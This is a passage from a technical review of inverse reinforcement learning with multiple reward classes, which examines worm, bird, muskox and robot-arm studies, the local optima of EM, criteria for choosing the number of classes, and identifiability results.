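The model assumes that a worm tends to keep moving as before, and that it departs from this to reach more valuable states. The probability of going from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

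$$\pi(s'\mid s)\propto P(s'\mid s)\,e^{v(s')}$$

Here $P$ describes the movement expected from inertia alone, and $v$ is the value of a state, which includes the rewards the worm can expect later. If inertia makes two next states equally likely but worms enter one of them three times as often, that state's value is higher by $\log 3$, or about 1.10. The fit also favours similar values for similar states. Unlike EM, it can't get stuck in a local optimum.

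Fed worms most valued a steady 20°C. They preferred to be warming up when they were colder than that and cooling down when they were warmer, which Yamaguchi and colleagues call *directed migration*. They also tended to move along lines of constant temperature, or *isothermal migration*. Starved worms showed isothermal migration but not directed migration, and they valued 20°C less than the temperatures around it.

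The team tested these results in several ways. A model with both temperature and its rate of change predicted fed worms' movements better than one with temperature alone (p = 0.0002). The team created 1,000 artificial data sets by shuffling the recorded temperatures while preserving how smoothly they changed over time. Both kinds of migration were stronger in the real data than in these artificial sets (p < 0.001). Both also appeared in a second strain of worms, which lacked a type of nerve cell unrelated to this behaviour.

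The strongest check came from removing other nerve cells. Worms without AFD cells, which respond to changes in temperature, showed no directed migration. They headed for colder areas and seemed to rely only on the current temperature. Worms without AWC cells, which also respond to temperature changes, behaved normally. Neither the fit nor the cells' known properties could have shown that the behaviour depends on AFD cells but not on AWC cells.

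This is stronger evidence than a correlation with dopamine or pupil size, because the researchers changed the nervous system and observed the effect. It confirms that directed migration is a distinct part of the worms' behaviour, but not that the worms lost a reward. A worm without AFD cells may want to reach 20°C as much as before but be unable to tell whether it is getting warmer. If the model is built on the assumption that the worm can tell, the fitted reward will make the worm look indifferent to reaching 20°C.

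The method also does not capture the sharp turns that occasionally interrupt the worms' long, gently curving runs. Most of the data come from the runs, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found no relationship between the inferred values and how often the worms turned sharply.

### From known groups to unknown ones

Hirakawa, Yamashita and colleagues (2018), in *Can AI predict animal movements?*, used IRL to fill gaps in the tracks of shearwaters, a type of seabird. Such gaps occur when an animal moves out of sight or a recording device fails. IRL suits this task because the positions before and after a gap are known, so a model can compare possible routes between them. According to Ke and colleagues, the study identified features of the environment that the birds prefer, and the estimated rewards showed that males and females prefer different routes. Ke and colleagues also describe a 2014 study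 that mapped the rewards of rats in a square area before and after training and found that the rewards had changed.

These studies group animals by feeding, sex or training instead of inferring the groups with a model. The number of groups is therefore set in advance, and what each group means doesn't depend on how an analyst interprets a reward map. The results support the basic assumption of mixture models that animals of one species can behave as if they had different rewards. They don't show that a mixture model would find the same groups without labels.

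Finding groups is much harder than comparing known ones. Suppose that male birds take the coastal route 60% of the time and females 40%. With 50 birds of each sex and ten choices per bird, the difference between the groups would be unmistakable. But someone who knew both percentages would guess a single bird's sex correctly from its ten choices only 73% of the time. A mixture model would also have to estimate the percentages without knowing which birds belong together. Ecologists often have only a few dozen tracks.

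The worm data would allow a direct test of whether a mixture model can discover real groups. Researchers could pool the tracks of fed and starved worms, hide the labels and fit a mixture with two classes. If the classes matched the feeding conditions, this would be some of the best evidence so far that it can. If they instead separated worms on the warm plates from worms on the cool ones, a difference in circumstances would appear in the model as a difference in what the animals want.

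## Why the number of reward classes is hard to settle

Nobody knows the right number of reward classes for taxi drivers or for mice in a maze, whereas an analyst who hid the worms' labels would still know that there were two groups. Researchers also differ in what they count as a class. Mone and colleagues define a class by a goal together with the strategy for reaching it, so two people who want the same thing but pursue it differently can belong to different classes.

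### Good predictions from the wrong classes

EM improves a solution in steps, so it can stop at one that no small change would improve, even when a better one exists. Snoswell and colleagues built a simulated benchmark, ElementWorld, partly to measure how much this matters. An agent walks from the bottom of a grid to the top, through lanes of water, dirt and grass. Each agent prefers one of these elements, with a penalty of 1 for each step on it and 10 for each step on either of the others.

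Suppose EM starts with one class for agents that like both water and grass and two classes for agents that like dirt. A path over six cells of water has a penalty of 6 for an agent that likes water and 60 for one that likes dirt, so the E step gives the dirt classes almost no responsibility for that path. The M step therefore never moves the dirt classes towards water, and the classes stay wrong.

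The predictions can still be good. If the three kinds of agent are equally common, the mixed class covers two thirds of them and predicts that half of these will cross water. That is one third of all agents, the same as a separate water class would predict. The mixed class loses likelihood mainly because it predicts that agents will take whichever of its two lanes is nearer.

Snoswell and colleagues fitted three classes to 100 paths in each of 100 random worlds and tested them on another 100 paths. The table shows the averages, and lower is better in every column. Class error is 0 when the assignment is perfect and about 1 when it is no better than chance. Reward error is the true reward an agent would lose by acting on the learned rewards, once the learned classes are matched to the true ones as favourably as possible.

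| Start | Negative log-likelihood | Class error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRL fit to each cluster | 19.65 | 0.03 | 3.70 |
| Cluster averages | 19.76 | 0.04 | 4.49 |
| Random | 20.05 | 0.13 | 6.75 |
| True labels supplied | 19.65 | 0.04 | 3.65 |

Random starts reached likelihoods within 2% of the best, but their class error was about four times as high and their reward error nearly twice as high. Snoswell and colleagues conclude that many solutions have almost equal likelihoods but very different rewards.

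The averages don't fully establish this. The 95% confidence interval for the class error of random starts is ±0.07, which is very wide if all 100 runs went slightly wrong. An interval that wide is more likely if about one run in ten failed badly and the others did well. In that case, the failed runs may have had clearly lower likelihoods, which an average over all the worlds would obscure. Comparing many starts within the same world would show whether an analyst could have spotted the failed runs by their likelihoods.

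The team also varied K from 1 to 5. Class error was lowest at three, the true number of classes, and reward error levelled off there. But calculating either error requires knowing the true classes, so researchers can't use them to choose K for real behaviour such as the Porto taxi trips.

### Extra classes absorb model error

Even if EM always found the best solution, a slightly wrong model would tend to need more classes than really exist. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (Pohle, Langrock and colleagues, 2017) showed this with simulated animal movements. The animals had two states, with steps averaging 0.5 units in one and 4 units in the other, and a 10% chance of switching states at each step.

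The team then simulated 100 data sets of 5,000 steps for each of several complications, adding one complication at a time, and fitted models that ignored it. The models had two to five states, and each was fitted from 150 random starts. The team chose the number of states separately by AIC, BIC and ICL. AIC works like BIC but has a smaller penalty per parameter, 2 instead of BIC's 8.5 for 5,000 steps. ICL resembles BIC but also favours states that overlap little. The table shows how often each criterion chose more than the true two states.

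| Complication that the model ignores | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Large errors in 0.5% of the steps | 100% | 70% | 42% |
| More very long steps than the model allows | 100% | 100% | 74% |
| Switching depends on the time of day | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Individuals differ in average step length | 97% | 21% | 4% |
| Stays in a state have a typical length | 100% | 100% | 0% |
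| Switching depends on the last two states | 100% | 98% | 8% |
| Average step length drifts within each state | 100% | 95% | 0% |

A third state adds six parameters to the basic model. BIC favours adding it if the log-likelihood rises by about 26, or only 0.005 per step, so a small mismatch between the two-state model and the data is enough to justify a third state. With the very long steps, for example, the third state covers the part of the distribution that the second state fits poorly. ICL did well here because the two true states were very distinct. Pohle and colleagues found that ICL does much worse than BIC when the real states overlap, as resting and foraging often do.

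Switching reward models are hidden Markov models too, so they can go wrong in the same ways. In a simple Markov chain, the most probable length of a stay in any class is one step, but a mouse needs at least six steps to walk from the maze entrance to the water port. Mice also have turning habits that make each choice depend on the one before, and most of the labyrinth models leave this out. Either mismatch could produce an extra class.

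AIC selected too many states in 63% of runs, even when the model was otherwise correct. This matters for studies that choose K by held-out log-likelihood, because AIC and cross-validation tend to select the same model when there are enough data. A held-out score that keeps rising with K is therefore weak evidence for more classes. BIC performed fairly well when individuals differed, but the differences were mild, with average step lengths varying by about 15%.

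The same thing happened with real data. Pohle and colleagues analysed 25,103 hourly positions of one female muskox in Greenland. Biologists expected three or four states, such as resting, feeding and moving, but AIC and BIC were still improving at nine. In the five-state model, two states involved almost no movement, averaging 3.4 and 10.8 metres an hour. The GPS collar's error is about 10 metres, which may explain the difference between them. None of the models included the animal's daily rhythm, and this omission probably also favoured extra states.

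When Zhu and colleagues fitted TRAIL-IRL to 140 autumn migrations by 79 storks, they tried to keep differences in randomness from creating extra reward classes. A mixture with four reward classes and three levels of randomness had a better BIC than mixtures with a single level of randomness. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a class that migrates southwest, and older birds to one that stays in the north. The method groups unlabelled tracks, so the birds' ages are a modest external check on these two classes.

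The levels of randomness may also reflect air currents, which the model doesn't include. Birds with more random movements tended to be further ahead on the route, which Zhu and colleagues link to earlier findings that leading birds search for rising air and others follow them. If so, the leaders' apparent randomness is a search for rising air. The model also treats the 140 tracks as independent, although many birds contributed more than one. The repeat tracks could be used to test whether a bird stays in the same class from year to year.

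### How the definition of a state affects the classes

Leaving information out of the states can increase the apparent number of reward classes. For example, a robot arm might lower its gripper when the gripper is empty and lift it when the gripper holds a cup. If the analyst's states don't record whether the gripper is full, the arm appears to do opposite things in the same state, and two reward classes explain this better than one. If the states do record it, a single reward for delivering the cup may be enough.

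Sheng and colleagues had to define such states when they applied their switching model, PRISM, to BridgeData V2, a collection of tasks people performed with remotely operated robot arms. They used an existing neural network to turn each video frame into a list of numbers, then grouped these lists into 2,048 states with k-means. They also grouped the arm's movements into 32 actions. A typical demonstration passes through only about eight of the states.

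The choice of encoder changed the states. With the SigLIP2 encoder, a demonstration returned to each of its states 11.8 times on average, compared with 7.1 for DINOv2, because SigLIP2 put visibly different frames into the same state. DINOv2 also gave better held-out scores in every comparison. The scores alone don't show whether both encoders lead to the same classes.

The held-out score rises up to K = 6. The table's third column shows the gain over a single class, and the last shows the natural logarithm of K.

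| K | Held-out log-likelihood | Gain over K = 1 | log K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.52 | – | 0 |
| 2 | −1.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 3 | −1.43 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 4 | −1.17 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 5 | −0.97 | 1.55 | 1.61 |
| 6 | −0.82 | 1.70 | 1.79 |

The gains are very close to log K, as one would expect if PRISM's network received each action before the model predicted it. This is also the suspected problem with its labyrinth scores. Suppose an operator has one goal throughout, and the 32 actions fall into two equally common groups. A model with two classes can assign one group to each class. If its network has already received the action, the network can always pick the right class, which doubles the "probability" of every action and adds log 2 to the score. With K groups and K classes, the gain is log K.

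Real switching could produce the same gains only if the classes almost never shared an action and the network could predict nearly every switch, which seems unlikely for an arm under human control. As described, PRISM's network can take an image encoding as input instead of the state and action, so the explanation depends on which input the team used here. This experiment didn't penalize rapid switching, so the network was free to change class at every step.

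Sheng and colleagues chose K = 4 because with five or more classes, segments became very short and the extra classes captured only brief gripper adjustments. They named the four classes "approach/depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The segments have sharp boundaries and look similar across different objects and settings, so the classes probably correspond to something in the recordings. But "approach/depart" includes moving both towards and away from an object, so it describes a kind of movement rather than a goal.

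### Gradual drift or sudden switches

The last row of the simulation table shows that smooth change can look like extra classes. The simulation had two states, but average step length drifted within each, and AIC chose five states in 72% of runs. Sudden switches can also be mistaken for smooth change when they happen at different moments and are averaged over bouts, as in dynamic IRL.

To tell whether an individual's reward drifts smoothly or switches suddenly, researchers need several choices from that individual during the change. Suppose a mouse picks left 90% of the time when it wants water and 10% of the time when it wants to go home. If its reward drifts smoothly, it picks left 50% of the time halfway through the change. A group of mice that switch suddenly also picks left 50% of the time when half of them have switched, so one choice per mouse can't separate the two explanations.

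Five choices can show whether a mouse's behaviour changed gradually or switched abruptly. A mouse that drifts gradually and stays near the halfway point for those five choices makes the same choice every time in about 6% of cases. A mouse that switched abruptly before or after them makes the same choice every time in 59% of cases. If the change takes only one or two choices, the data can't show whether it was gradual.

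Mice may also drift at different times, which makes the choices within a bout resemble each other even without sudden switches. This is another reason to give the smooth model separate timing for each bout. An outside event that marks when the change could have begun, such as a drink or a change in the rules, also helps, because researchers can then line up the halfway period across bouts without relying on either model's estimate of its timing.

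Compromises between two goals, like those in the example of the walkers, are another clue that an individual is blending rewards instead of switching.

### When repeated choices determine the classes

Economists have worked out when a mixture of decision-makers is identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine the classes. In the simplest case, two types of driver repeatedly choose between a fast and a short road. If each driver makes two trips, the data give three independent probabilities, but the model has five unknowns: the share of one type, and each type's preference on each trip. With three trips, there are seven probabilities and seven unknowns, and the data generally determine the types.

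If preferences stay constant and nothing else about the choice varies, distinguishing K types of driver requires $2K-1$ trips per driver, or five for three types. *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2009) showed that variation in circumstances, such as the weather or the price of a toll, can replace some of this repetition. Three trips per driver are enough if the circumstances take at least as many values as there are types and the types respond to them differently enough.

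These results assume that the types exist. Suppose instead that drivers' probabilities of taking the fast road are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If each driver makes three trips, a quarter of them will never take the fast road, a quarter will take it once, a quarter twice and a quarter all three times. A mixture of two equally common types, who take it 21% and 79% of the time, predicts the same split, so data from more drivers couldn't distinguish the two explanations. A fourth trip per driver could, because 17% of drivers would take the fast road exactly twice if there were two types, compared with 20% if the probabilities were evenly spread.

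This simple case is not enough for reward models because each choice affects the next situation. In an earlier version, *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2006) require six observations per person when types also differ in how their circumstances evolve. They also assume that any situation can follow any other in a single step, which rules out most mazes and road networks, where a traveller can only move to a neighbouring location.

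Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found that the six-observation result can determine the types separately at each location without showing how they match up across locations. For example, an analyst might learn that one type turns left 80% of the time at junction A and the other 30%, and that the figures at junction B are 90% and 20%. The analyst still wouldn't know whether the type that favours left at A also favours it at B.

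Higgins and Jochmans close the gap by using sequences that connect the locations, and they need only four observations per person. Their three conditions are roughly as follows:

- From every location, the types differ enough in where they go next, and the histories that led there also differ enough between types.
- For every location, some round trips have different probabilities for different types.
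- One location has a connection to or from every other location that all types sometimes use.

The number of types, K, is then the rank of a table of observed probabilities, so the data determine K as well. But the first condition fails on a road segment with only one exit, where all drivers make the same next move. Longer sequences can solve this because the drivers may take different routes later.

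Real data are also limited. Higgins and Jochmans simulated two types, one that usually changed its choice from one period to the next and one that usually repeated it. The true share of the first type was 40%. Even with such different types and 500 sequences of four choices, the estimate of that share had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points.

*Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs* (2022) estimates how much data is enough to assign every trajectory to the correct class. The required number of trajectories grows with $K^2S$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $S$ is the number of states, and their required length grows with $K^{3/2}$. Going from two classes to four takes four times as many trajectories, each nearly three times as long. The result leaves out constants that depend on how different the classes are, so researchers can't use it to calculate exactly how much data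 to collect.

All of these results concern types that stay the same within a sequence. Hu and Shum studied types that can change over time, as in a switching model. According to Higgins and Jochmans, Hu and Shum's 2012 result requires the observed variable to have exactly as many values as there are types, and also requires outside knowledge about how the types are ordered. A maze with 127 locations and three reward classes doesn't meet the first requirement.

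### What a change of environment adds

Even when a class's choice probabilities are known, its reward has one unknown value per state. A second environment with the same reward can help. In the earlier example with 100 states and four actions, two environments have 200 unknown values in total, and comparing the two policies gives 400 equations, though some may be redundant.

*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turns this count into a test. The equations determine the reward up to an added constant exactly when their matrix has rank 199, one less than the number of unknowns. The matrix depends only on the discount factors and the probabilities that each action leads to each new state, so researchers can check a planned change to a maze before running any animals. If they have to estimate those probabilities, small errors can make the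 rank misleading.

Changing only the discount factor can also work, provided that different actions lead to sufficiently different states. Experimenters can't set a mouse's patience directly, but they could effectively lower the discount factor by ending trials at random. If each step has a 10% chance of ending the trial, a reward one step later is worth 10% less than before.

The paper proves that the reward can't be fully determined, however many environments are observed, if the state includes a variable that evolves independently of everything else, such as the weather. For example, adding 5 to the reward on every rainy day doesn't change any decisions, because nobody can control whether it rains. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of behaviour, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know how much a driver dislikes rain.

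For a mixture, the analyst must also match the classes in the first environment to those in the second. The simplest way is to follow the same individuals through the change. For example, recording the same taxi drivers before and after a road closure would provide both the repeated choices that separate the classes and the second environment that narrows down their rewards.

### Tests a study could run

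To check for local optima, a researcher could fit the model from 50 random starts and keep every solution whose likelihood is close to the best. They could then compare these solutions using the class error and reward error from ElementWorld, treating each solution in turn as the truth. The reward error ignores differences that don't affect the best behaviour, and it works even when solutions have different numbers of classes. If the solutions disagree, the study should report more than the best one.

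A second test asks whether a single reward could have produced the apparent classes:

1. Fit one reward to the real data.
2. Use it to simulate 99 data sets with the same number of individuals, starting points and trajectory lengths.
3. Put each one through the same selection, padding and division into states as the real data.
4. Fit models with one and two classes to each, and record how much the second class improves the held-out score.

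Chance alone would make the improvement in the real data larger than in all 99 simulations only 1% of the time. But such a result only rules out the particular single-reward model that was simulated. The work of Pohle and colleagues suggests a stricter test, in which the simulated individuals have one reward plus a complication, such as a turning habit or different levels of randomness. Another test would draw their rewards from a continuum. Distinct classes become convincing when none of these alternatives can match the real improvement.

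Researchers can also test the number of classes by simulating data from the fitted classes and fitting the model again. When Alvarez and Noda did this with their seven pedestrian profiles, the new fit found eight. If a model can't recover its own classes from a simulated dataset the same size as the original, we have little reason to trust the number it found in real behaviour.

Pohle and colleagues recommend deciding which numbers of states are plausible before fitting the models, then inspecting each model and checking where its predictions fail. When several models remain reasonable, they advise reporting all of them, which they say researchers in movement ecology hardly ever do. For reward models, this would mean publishing the maps for three, four and five classes, so that readers can see which rewards stay the same when the number of classes changes.
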